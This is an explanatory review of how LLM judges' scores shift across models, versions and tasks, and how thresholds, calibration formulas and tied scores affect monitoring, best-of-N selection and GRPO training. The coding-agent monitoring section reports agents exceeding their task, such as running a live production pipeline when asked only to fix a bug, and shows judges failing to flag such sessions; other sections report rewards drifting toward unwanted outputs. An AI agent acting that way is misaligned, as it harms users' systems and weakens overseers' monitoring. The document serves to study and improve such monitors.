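A threshold that works with one judge can fail when someone replaces the judge, updates it or uses it on a new task. If the new scores are just consistently higher or lower, moving the threshold fixes most of the problem. If the ranking of the outputs changes, or most of them get the same score, no threshold will reproduce the old decisions.

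### Essays with a pass mark

The most detailed evidence is Sunkavalli's August 2026 study of essay grading. He pre-registered the main part, fixing his hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1000, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 American school essays. On the Brazilian essays, the judges had similar correlations with the human scores despite a 219-point gap in severity between Llama 3.3 70B, which averaged 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which averaged 189 points below them.

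In a later, exploratory part of the study, Sunkavalli applied a pass mark of 600 to scores from Amazon's Nova Lite, which averaged 148 points below the human scores. Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1%, making it less accurate than a coin toss. He then estimated the average gap from 100 human-scored essays and added it to every Nova Lite score. This correction, called an offset, cut the wrong fails to 10% but raised the wrong passes to 16%.

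An offset can't remove the remaining 26% of errors because it doesn't change the order of the essays. Nova Lite's correlation with the human scores was only .47, so it often scored an essay above one that people had scored higher.

Some of the 26% may come from errors in the human scores, since nobody knows who gave them. The American essays allow a fairer test because two trained people scored each one. On one set of these essays, Sunkavalli used the second person's scores as the standard and set the pass mark at 4 out of 6. The first person wrongly failed 4% of the essays. The uncorrected judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86%, with a median of 66%, so human disagreement clearly doesn't account for most of the judges' wrong fails.

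### Why one offset may not be enough

The judges' harshness also seemed to depend on essay quality. Among the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth. Across all the essays, they averaged 88 points too low. Adding 88 to every score would leave the weakest fifth 150 points too high and the strongest 128 too low.

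This looks like compression, but regression to the mean would produce a similar pattern. Some essays with the highest human scores happened to get a generous rater, and some with the lowest got a harsh one, so even a perfect judge would score the top essays lower than the humans did, and the bottom essays higher, on average.

Sunkavalli checked for this by grouping the American essays by the first person's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the second person's. The grouping didn't depend on the second person's luck, so luck can't create the pattern. On two of the four sets, all 11 judges still became harsher, relative to the second person, as the essays got better. The median change from weak to strong essays was 0.72 points on a scale with a range of 5, and 3.28 points on one with a range of 12. A third set showed no compression. On the fourth, which contained long narratives,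 the judges became more generous as the essays got better.

Compression therefore occurs on some tasks, but the figures for the Brazilian essays probably overstate it. It matters more when there are several thresholds. With a single pass mark, the offset only has to be right near that mark, and a developer could estimate it from essays in that range. A school that also awards distinctions needs a correction that works higher up the scale, where the right offset may be much larger.

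### Two sessions from a coding agent

*Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) shows the same problem in safety monitoring. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, planted failures such as leaked passwords and unauthorised deletions in records of real coding sessions. Sixteen models then scored 2,904 of these sessions for severity, from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophe).

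Two sessions show how far the judges could differ. In the first, which had a reference score of 8, an agent asked only to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline, changing live data in ways that were hard to undo. In the second, which had a reference score of 2, an agent saved a website token to a file, but tokens of that type are publicly visible by design.

| Judge | Production pipeline | Public token | Flagged at a threshold of 7 |
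|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8 | 2 | Pipeline |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 | Pipeline |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 | Pipeline |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 | Both |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | Neither |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 | Neither |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 | Neither |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 | Neither |

A threshold of 5 would give the right verdict on both sessions with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. No threshold would work for GPT-5.5 or Sonnet 4.6, because each gave the two sessions the same score. But two hand-picked sessions don't show which judge is best. Over the whole dataset, GPT-5.5 had one of the smallest average errors, at 0.90 points.

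The reference scores also came from models. Several models scored and reviewed each session in stages, using information about the planted failure that the judges didn't have. Apollo Research adjusted this process until its staff agreed with the result in 99 of 100 sessions they checked by hand. A judge's measured error is still its disagreement with other models, and some judges may do well because they share those models' tendencies. The disagreements among the judges don't depend on the reference scores.

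Averaging the scores of different models worked better than averaging several scores from one model. Averaging repeated scores from one model reduces random variation but not consistent bias. If Sonnet 4.6 tends to score violations on internal systems too leniently, ten more runs won't correct that. Models from different companies have different biases, which partly cancel. The errors of Claude models had correlations of up to .78 with each other, so adding a second Claude model improves accuracy less than adding another company's model. The average error fell from 0.90 points for GPT-5.5 alone to 0.85 with Opus 4.8 added, and to 0.82 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as well. These gains are somewhat overstated because Apollo Research chose the best combinations using the same sessions on which it measured them.

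Averaging judges' scores still requires a new threshold. The scores from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 average 6 for the pipeline session and 5 for the token session. These averages rank the two sessions correctly, but a threshold of 7 now flags neither.

### When the judge is updated

Updating a judge can change its severity as much as replacing it. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays.

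| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would see its average fall by 133 points, about three-quarters of the standard deviation of the human scores, even if its students wrote as well as before. Correcting each version's scores with 100 human-scored essays removed this false decline on average and left an error of no more than about 13 points in 95% of simulated cases.

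Newer models weren't consistently harsher or more lenient, even within the Sonnet family. Newer or larger models aren't consistently better judges either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found a robust gain in accuracy at only one step up in Qwen3 model size, and none between neighbouring releases of MiniMax.

A change in the average is only one of the things that can go wrong. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge's score for an item as

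score = g(w · z + b)

Here z is the judge's assessment of the item on each criterion, such as soundness or novelty, and w is the weight given to each criterion. The number b shifts the result up or down by the same amount for every item, and g converts the result to the rating scale. If an update changes only b, the items stay in order and a new threshold can restore the old decisions. If it changes w, some items change order. If g becomes flat, items with different assessments get the same score.

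Zhang and Yang tested three judge updates on proposals for machine learning research, and each went wrong in a different way. The table gives the change in average score in standard deviations, the share of the old judge's top 30% that fell outside the new judge's top 30%, and the new judge's tie rate.

| Update | Average score | Top 30% replaced | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 higher | 37% | 18% |
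| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 lower | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 59% | 86% |

Qwen mostly became more generous. Gemma's average hardly moved because two large changes cancelled out. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations harsher on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated weakest, and 0.43 more generous on the third they had rated strongest. Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

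GPT-5.5 was a harsher judge than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations, which is an ordinary change in severity. With a threshold of 6, the two versions disagreed about whether to accept 32.7% of the proposals. Zhang and Yang converted the GPT-5.4 scores to GPT-5.5's scale, using a formula they had fitted on 48 calibration items, and the disagreement fell to 19.1%. The conversion makes the old judge's decisions more like the new judge's, which helps keep records comparable but doesn't show that either judge was right.

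### A threshold that cannot be tuned

Severity and clustering cause different problems. Suppose a developer has 1,000 agent sessions, 50 of them dangerous, and enough staff to review 50. A severe judge ranks the sessions perfectly but scores each one two points too low. Lowering the threshold from 8 to 6 fixes this completely.

Another judge gives 930 sessions a 7, 20 sessions an 8 and the other 50 a lower score. A threshold of 7 sends 950 sessions to review, and a threshold of 8 sends 20. Any formula that uses only the score gives all 930 sessions the same result, so it can't send just some of them to review. If 40 of the dangerous sessions are among those 930, the staff can review the 20 sessions with an 8 and a random 30 of the 930, which will find one or two of the 40 on average.

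A cluster at 10, the end of the scale, would be just as hard to divide as one at 7. Zhang and Yang don't report which score Mistral favoured. A cluster causes harm when it mixes outputs that need action with outputs that don't, but not when every session in it is harmless.

A lenient judge can push many scores to the top of the scale, and subtracting a fixed offset can't separate them again. If a judge adds three points to every score on a 1–10 scale, capped at 10, answers that deserved 7, 8, 9 or 10 all get a 10. Subtracting three points then gives them all a 7. An offset is therefore much safer when few scores are at either end of the scale.

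When a judge's scores cluster on one value, the better remedy is to change the judge or its prompt. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reduced the share of calibration items that received Mistral's most common score from 90% to 65%, while changing the temperature made almost no difference. Mistral could still detect differences between proposals. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it listed more for proposals with known flaws than for sound ones, so a count of defects might have worked better than the score. The same version of Mistral separated good code from bad normally in code reviews, so a test on that task would not have revealed the problem.

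### Moving a threshold to a new dataset

A threshold can appear to transfer well when it has very little effect. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) studied scorers that look for made-up facts. Most are neither LLM judges nor reward models. They have a model answer the same question several times, then score each claim in one answer from 0 to 1 by how well the other answers support it. The reasoning is that made-up claims are less likely than accurate ones to recur across answers.

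For answers from Llama 4 Maverick, Bouchard and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on half of the data. F1 combines the share of accepted claims that are true with the share of true claims that are accepted, and a perfect score is 1. They then applied thresholds chosen on a set of biographies to questions about science and geography, and vice versa. Compared with a threshold chosen for the same dataset, F1 fell by at most 0.028 for claims and 0.049 for sentences. They concluded that a developer can reuse a threshold on a new subject with little loss.

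The losses look larger when the scorers are compared with simply accepting every claim. About 69% of the claims in the biographies were true, so accepting them all would give an F1 of about 0.81. One of the best scorers reached 0.840 with its own threshold and 0.812 with the borrowed one, so the loss of 0.028 wiped out its advantage over accepting everything. On the science and geography questions, accepting every claim would give about 0.85, and none of the three scorers tested did better with any threshold. Thresholds that accept nearly everything will transfer well between datasets of mostly true claims, but they are of little use because they reject few false claims.

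Moving a threshold from one scorer to another did more obvious damage. One sentence scorer measures how similar two texts are. When Bouchard and colleagues applied its threshold to a scorer that checks whether one sentence implies another, F1 fell from 0.60 to 0.31 on the biographies and from 0.70 to 0.21 on the other questions. The similarity scorer rescales its scores in a way that probably leaves few below 0.5, so a sensible threshold for it would reject most true sentences when applied to the other scorer. Moving the threshold the opposite way did little harm. Most swaps between scorers of whole claims were harmless too, but the high share of true claims may again explain why.

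### Recalibrating a judge for a new task

Developers could also keep the threshold and carry over a formula that corrects the scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* with 13 judges on eight tasks, including mathematics, coding and summarising. Each judge stated the probability, from 0 to 1, that an answer was correct. Afrin and Shihab fitted each formula on 24 labelled answers from one task and applied it to another task, across 1,176 combinations of judge, tasks and the model that wrote the answers.

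Two of the formulas work on the log-odds of the stated probability s, where logit(s) = log(s / (1 − s)):

temperature scaling: σ(logit(s) / T)

Platt scaling: σ(a · logit(s) + b)

Temperature scaling moves the probabilities either toward 0.5 or away from it. With T = 2, 0.9 becomes 0.75, 0.1 becomes 0.25 and 0.5 stays the same. Platt scaling also has an offset, b, which raises or lowers all the probabilities.

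The table gives results for the 448 combinations in the main analysis. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better.

| Formula | Labels used to fit it | Average change in Brier score | Made the Brier score worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt | Old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | Old task | −0.078 | 33% |
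| Temperature | Old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Sixteen labels from the new task helped more than 24 from the old one. Among the formulas fitted on the old task, temperature scaling was much safer than Platt scaling, probably because it has no offset to carry over. An offset learned on a task where most answers are right will make the judge's adjusted scores too high on a task where most are wrong.

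The best formula lowered the judges' average Brier score from 0.414 to about 0.24, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 0.5. Much of this improvement may come from pulling badly overconfident probabilities toward the middle. Most of the judges were small open models, which may explain their poor original scores.

Better probabilities may also leave the decisions unchanged. Temperature scaling, the most successful formula in the table, never moves a score across 0.5, so it would change no verdict at that threshold. Platt scaling can move scores across 0.5, and this made decisions worse when Afrin and Shihab fitted it on all the other tasks together and accepted answers that scored at least 0.5. The share accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty for the decisions, under a rule fixed in advance, rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

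The difference between the two tasks in the share of correct answers only weakly predicted the harm from Platt scaling, so it is of little use for telling in advance which corrections will fail. The correlation was .25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it fell to .09 when another model wrote the answers.

An LLM judge's offset can change with the rubric as well as the task. When Sunkavalli replaced the five separate criteria for the Brazilian essays with a single overall score, the judges' severity changed by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), changing only the numbers on the scale shifted scores by an average of 4 points out of 100 for GPT-5.4 and 57 for Llama 3.1 8B. Reward models' score levels can also shift from one prompt to the next within a single task.

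### Comparing the remedies

Most remedies start with calibration items that both people and the judge have scored. An offset adds the average difference between the human and judge scores to every judge score. Linear equating also stretches or shrinks the judge's scores so that their spread matches that of the human scores. Equipercentile equating replaces each judge score with the human score at the same percentile, so a score at the judge's 80th percentile becomes the score at the human 80th percentile. Sunkavalli compared all three methods using 100 calibration essays. In the table, the typical error is the root-mean-square error averaged over the judges, and the other columns are for Nova Lite with a pass mark of 600.

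| Correction | Typical error, in points | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear equating | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile equating | 178 | 14% | 14% |

The three corrections gave similar decisions because, for a single pass mark, each only moves the threshold. Adding 148 points to every score and passing essays at 600 is the same as leaving the scores alone and passing essays at 452. Equipercentile equating aims to pass the same share of essays as people do, so it wrongly passes about as many essays as it wrongly fails. All three corrections wrongly pass or fail at least 26% of the essays.

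A developer with only one threshold could therefore skip the formula and choose the threshold directly from the calibration items. An advantage is that the developer must then decide which error is worse. A monitor that looks for sabotage should probably accept many false alarms to avoid a miss, and none of the three formulas accounts for that.

A small number of calibration items gives most of the improvement. An offset reduced the typical error for the essays from 191 points to 167 with 10 items, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. More flexible methods need more data. Equipercentile equating did worse than a plain offset by this measure, and Sunkavalli attributes this to overfitting, in which a formula fits chance patterns in a small sample.

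Isotonic regression, another flexible method, fits a series of steps that never go down, so it can correct a judge that is generous at one end of the scale and harsh at the other. It can merge scores but cannot reorder them or split a cluster. It helped with the update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and with one use of the Qwen scores. Zhang and Yang combined the corrected old scores with a limited number of new ones to predict which proposals the new Qwen would put in its top 30%, and the correction raised the F1 score from 0.777 to 0.833. It did not help predict the new Qwen's individual scores, where its average error was 0.85 points, compared with 0.83 for no correction and 0.81 for a straight line. For Gemma, every correction they tried did worse than no correction.

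Mistral had the lowest average error in that comparison, 0.06 points after correction with a method much like equipercentile equating. This result is uninformative, because Mistral gave nearly everything the same score, which made its scores easy to predict. A small error after correction is therefore never a substitute for examining the scores themselves.

Percentile thresholds avoid formulas. A team might review the highest-scoring 5% of sessions, whatever their scores. Neither an offset nor compression changes which sessions that selects, as long as the scores don't tie. But the number of reviews no longer depends on how many sessions are dangerous. Out of 1,000 sessions, the team would review 50 whether 5 or 200 were dangerous, so a new model that misbehaved far more often wouldn't trigger more reviews.

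Percentile thresholds also fail when a new judge ranks the proposals differently. GPT-5.5's top 30% left out 27% of the proposals in GPT-5.4's top 30%. But the top 30% also differed by 18% between two runs of GPT-5.5, so only about 9 percentage points came from the change of version. For Gemma, the top 30% differed by 39% between the two versions, by 24% between repeat runs of the old version, and by 11% between repeat runs of the new one.

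Some developers put scored examples or a marking scheme in the prompt instead of correcting the scores afterwards. This can make the scores about as high as they should be overall without improving the ranking. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), this approach brought scores for 55 physics essays closer to the human scores, but the correlations between the judges' rankings and the human ranking stayed between −.02 and .11. With a threshold on those scores, about the right number of essays might pass, but which ones passed would be almost random.

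Developers need to check their chosen remedy after every update. Sunkavalli found that having both versions of a judge score the same 20 essays would detect four of his five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point change from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, would take about 100 essays. The difference between two versions' scores varied across essays with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, so the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of roughly 11 to 23 points.

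Zhang and Yang suggest first checking whether the scores cluster, and not using a judge that gives more than half of the calibration items the same score. They then suggest comparing how the old and new judges rank the items. If the rankings differ by more than those from two runs of the same version, the new judge should rescore everything. Only a judge that passes both checks is worth correcting with a formula. They proposed these rules after seeing much of their data, and later tried them on two other pairs of judges, both of which qualified for correction.

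The choice of calibration items matters as much as their number. On the 48 items, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed about 12.5% of the accept decisions, far below the 32.7% for ordinary proposals. Calibration items that all get similar scores are worse still. The old Gemma gave every calibration item between 6 and 8, and a straight line fitted to 24 of them came out as

new score = 2.5 × old score − 11.67

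This turns an 8 into 8.3 and a 6 into 3.3, but a 4 into −1.7. Calibration items therefore need to cover the whole range of quality the judge will score, with many close to the threshold.

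## What tied and compressed scores do to preference learning

Preference learning depends only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so a score at the end of the scale is not harmful in itself. Ties and compressed scores are harmful when answers of different quality get the same score, or scores so close that noise in the judge's scoring determines their order.

### Building preference pairs

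When two scores tie, a developer building training pairs must drop the pair or pick a winner at random. For the Llama 70B judge that Girrbach and colleagues tested on the 1–5 scale, dropping the ties would leave 57.5% of the pairs, and 87% of those would have the right label. Picking winners at random would keep every pair, but only 71% of the labels would be right. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, random labels pull the reward margin toward zero, as if the two answers were equally good.

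Dropping ties also leaves mostly pairs with an obvious difference in quality, because judges tie more often on answers of similar quality. A model trained on these pairs probably learns more about avoiding bad answers than about improving good ones.

Scoring more answers per prompt makes it easier to find two with different scores. The lenient rater in the cutpoint example gave half of all answers a 5. If that rater scores four unrelated answers to a prompt, all four tie only 8% of the time, so the developer can nearly always pair a high-scoring answer with a lower one. But on 69% of prompts, at least two of the four get a 5, and the developer can't tell from the scores which of those is best.

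A judge can produce many ties by giving many items the lowest or highest score. In a pre-registered test, *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) had two judges score and rank text descriptions from a reinforcement learning task. The stronger judge gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, and half of the pairs built from its scores tied. When it ranked the descriptions instead, only 2.7% of pairs tied. The stronger judge was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the weaker one at ranking, but 1.8 points less accurate at scoring. The extreme scores were harmful here because they tied descriptions that the judge could tell apart.

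### Picking the best of several answers

In best-of-N selection, a model writes several answers to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. Suppose four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the pick is random and its average quality is 0.74.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measures success by recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieves:

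recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − quality of a random pick) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random pick)

All three qualities are averages over prompts. In the main test, GPT-5 used a 0 to 100 scale to score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The dataset's reference scores served as the true qualities. GPT-5's scores correlated at .47 with the reference scores, but its recovery was only 21%. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

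The overall correlation looks better than the recovery because it also measures how well the judge recognises prompts that get poor answers from every model. About 81% of the variation in reference scores was between prompts, which doesn't help the judge choose among answers to the same prompt. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell to .27. Five other judges showed the same pattern on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

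| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | .87 | .70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .59 | .42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | .56 | .47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .47 | .27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .31 | .23 | 18.6% |

The results also depend heavily on the candidate answers. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt in the main test, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to .82 and its recovery to 67%, but it was no better at separating the good answers. A developer who tests a judge on a mixture of good and terrible answers will therefore overestimate how well it picks among good ones.

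Ties explain part of the poor recovery. GPT-5 tied on 66.5% of pairs, compared with 16.1% for the reference scores. Some of its ties may be right, since two of the four answers came from the same model with the same instructions. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, but its ties come mostly from giving similar answers the same few of them. If all 20 were equally common, just 5% of random pairs would tie. In Landesberg's simulation, cutting a continuous score into 20 levels lowered recovery from 57.6% to 54.9%, and cutting it into five lowered it to 40.8%.

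Calibration doesn't fix this. Landesberg applied an order-preserving correction to the scores of all five judges, which raised their overall correlations by about 23% on average but lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points. This correction uses only the score, as do the formulas for correcting scores before applying a threshold, so answers that tied before still tie afterwards.

Breaking a tie requires information that isn't in the score. Answer length separates tied answers, but often in the wrong order. When Landesberg added it to the correction, recovery rose by 2.6 points, but the judges' agreement with the reference about which of two answers was better fell by 3.7 points.

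### Standardising scores within a group

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The size of each push depends on the answer's advantage, which *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives as

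A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose the model writes eight answers and the judge gives them all a 9. Every numerator is zero, so the group teaches the model nothing. (Programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

Suppose one of eight answers gets a 10 and the other seven get 9s. The mean is 9.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the 10 has an advantage of 0.875/0.331 = +2.65 and each 9 has −0.125/0.331 = −0.38. If the top answer had scored 9.01 instead, the numerators and the standard deviation would all be a hundred times smaller, and the advantages would be the same. One answer scored above seven tied ones always gets +2.65, no matter how small the difference is.

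When a judge separates the answers clearly, the top answer gets a smaller advantage. If the eight scores are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, that advantage is only +1.53. The squared advantages always add up to eight, so a group with one doubtful 10 has as much total weight as a group with large and obvious differences.

When answers deserve the same score, a judge's mistakes can determine which one training favors. Suppose eight answers are equally good, and the judge usually gives each a 9 but has a 10% chance of mistakenly giving each one a 10. About 57% of such groups will contain at least one 10, and training will push the model toward an answer that is no better than the rest. If the mistakes are random, these pushes mostly cancel over many prompts and only slow training. If longer or more flattering answers tend to get the extra points, the pushes add up.

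*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference. Scores of 1 and 10 produce the same advantages, −1 and +1, as scores of 9 and 10. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division. Its advantages for seven 9s and a 10 are −0.125 and +0.875, and they shrink a hundredfold if the 10 becomes a 9.01. This keeps the effects of small differences small, but it also weakens training when a judge compresses its scores.

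Ties cause a different problem when the judge's score is only one part of the reward. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) combined a score for the quality of a model's reasoning with a test of whether the answer worked. It proves that if every answer in the group gets the same quality score, standardisation removes that score's effect and only the test matters. The same would happen if the other part were a reward for correct formatting. If eight answers tie on quality and one has a formatting mistake, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 for the mistake alone.

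### Training experiments

There is little direct evidence on how tied scores affect training. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare training on single scores with training on comparisons, but none changes only the number of ties.

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research reports, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. They varied only how judgements were turned into rewards, keeping the training data, judge and number of answers per prompt the same. The table shows the overall score on a research-report benchmark after one and two passes through the training data. The untrained model scored 32.1.

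| Source of the reward | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| One overall score, Dr. GRPO | 36.0 | 37.4 |
| Scores on separate criteria | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Scores on separate criteria, Dr. GRPO | 37.0 | 37.5 |
| Scores on separate criteria, each standardised before combining (GDPO) | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Share of pairwise comparisons won | 46.3 | 50.6 |
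| Repeated tournaments, ten versions | 41.2–52.3 | 46.0–55.1 |

Training on one overall score improved the model at first, but the whole gain later disappeared, as the theory of amplified noise would predict. Dr. GRPO avoided this collapse but improved the model only a little. GDPO did as well as pairwise comparison by the end of training, so scores can work without comparisons. It standardises each criterion separately, which stops criteria with widely spread scores from outweighing those with narrowly spread scores.

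The ten tournament versions give an idea of how noisy these results are. With two answers per contest, running the tournament two, three and four times gave final scores of 53.0, 47.8 and 55.0. There is no obvious reason for three runs to do worst, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The 18-point gap between one overall score and pairwise comparison is much larger. However, the same model judged both the training and the final reports, so some of the gains may reflect its preferences.

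In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the noise in a judge's scores. For one example prompt, the scores for a group of answers all fell in a narrow band, and repeated scores for a single answer varied about as much as scores for different answers. On travel planning, the starting model beat a set of baseline answers 16.4% of the time. Its win rate was still 16.4% after GRPO with single scores, but was 41.8% after training on tournament rankings instead. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the judge that gave single scores received only the final answers, while the tournament judge also received the model's reasoning and tool use. The final evaluation covered the reasoning too.

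*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that an image-generation model trained on single scores gradually produced unnaturally dark pictures while its scores kept rising. The paper attributes this to the division by a small standard deviation. On a test of how well images matched their prompts, the starting model scored 61.3. Training on single scores lowered this to 58.8 with one reward model and raised it to 63.6 with another, while training on pairwise win rates raised it to 69.5. The win rates came from a third reward model, so part of the improvement may come from a better grader.

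### Reading the score from the token probabilities

If the judge's reported score hides a preference, the cheapest repair is to use the probability-weighted average, or expected score:

S = Σ k · p(k)

where the sum runs over the points k on the scale and p(k) is the judge's probability of giving score k. Suppose a judge splits its probability 55% to 45% between 5 and 4 for one answer, and 90% to 10% for another. The most likely score is 5 for both, but the expected scores are 4.55 and 4.90, so the tie is gone.

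Wang and colleagues measured how often a judge's average score correctly resolves a tie between likeliest scores. They also measured accuracy over all pairs, and the average score did better than the likeliest score in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when judges scored answers one at a time without giving explanations. A tie counts as half right.

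| Judge | Likeliest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% |

On pairs where the most likely scores differed, the two methods were about equally accurate, so nearly all of the gain comes from ties. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation first, the improvement fell from 4.0 to 2.3 points. Many newer models reason before they answer, so they may gain less from this method than these older judges did.

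Girrbach and colleagues compared three ways of using a judge's internal information: the expected score on a 1–10 scale, the probability that the judge outputs "yes" when prompted with whether an answer is good, and a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts quality from the judge's internal activity just before it gives a rating. The table shows average accuracy on ten sets of paired answers, with ties between ordinary scores broken at random.

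| Judge | Ordinary score | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Phi-4 14B | 74% | 80% | 76% | 79–80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

The expected score was the best choice for three judges and a bad one for the other two. Prometheus didn't follow the prompt, so its probabilities weren't on the score tokens. Wang and colleagues got good results from what appears to be the same model with a different prompt, so the failure may be easy to fix once a developer notices it. Qwen3 14B failed less visibly. When Girrbach and colleagues had it rank 22 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, its ordinary scores had a rank correlation of .40 with a ranking by GPT-5 mini, but its expected scores had a correlation of −.15. For Llama,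 using the expected score raised this correlation from .30 to .45.

Extreme scores can still rank answers well. Most of the "yes" probabilities were close to 0 or 1, but they ordered pairs about as accurately as ordinary scores did, because 0.998 is higher than 0.996. They were worse at measuring absolute quality. Llama's average correlation with quality ratings was .53 for the "yes" probabilities and .61 for ordinary scores.

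Girrbach and colleagues tried probes on three judges, and they worked for all three, including the two whose expected scores failed. Probes need training data and access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial judges. How well they work may also depend on the kind of data they are trained on. Phi-4's probe had a correlation of .43 with the GPT-5 mini ranking when its training data came from the same collection as the test prompts, and .33 when the data came from elsewhere.

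Decimal scores are harder to read this way. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) explains that a score such as 3.8 may take three tokens, so the probability of the first digit isn't the probability of the score. Its method therefore keeps whole-number scores and computes a continuous reward from the probabilities of all the possible scores.

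Expected scores almost never tie exactly, which creates a new risk in GRPO. If a judge reports a 5 for all eight responses in a group, the model learns nothing from the group. But if seven of those responses have expected scores of 4.90 and one has 4.91, using the expected scores gives the 4.91 response an advantage of +2.65. This helps only if such small differences are usually right. GPT-4o's averages were right in 72% of Wang and colleagues' ties, so they should help overall, but more than a quarter of the new training signal would be wrong. Wang and colleagues did not test the effect on training. Dr. GRPO may suit expected scores better because it keeps small differences small.

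### Comparing answers directly

A judge that compares two answers side by side has to notice their differences. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer separately and by comparing the two directly. Direct comparison cut the tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. When the separate scores tied but the reference had a preference, GPT-5 nearly always picked a winner in the direct comparison, and 78.5% of those verdicts were right. GPT-5 could therefore tell many of these answers apart even though it had given them the same score. The recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer.

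The advantage of comparisons disappeared in a stricter test, in which judges compared all six pairs among four answers. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12% of the possible gain with comparisons and 26% with separate scores. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 69% with comparisons and 80% with separate scores. Comparisons also used two to two and a half times as many tokens. Both samples are small, and GPT-5's 80% is so far above its 21% in the main test that the 40 prompts must be unusual or the set-up must have differed. The main test, which is larger, is better evidence that comparisons can reveal hidden preferences, but it doesn't show that they are the best way to choose among four answers.

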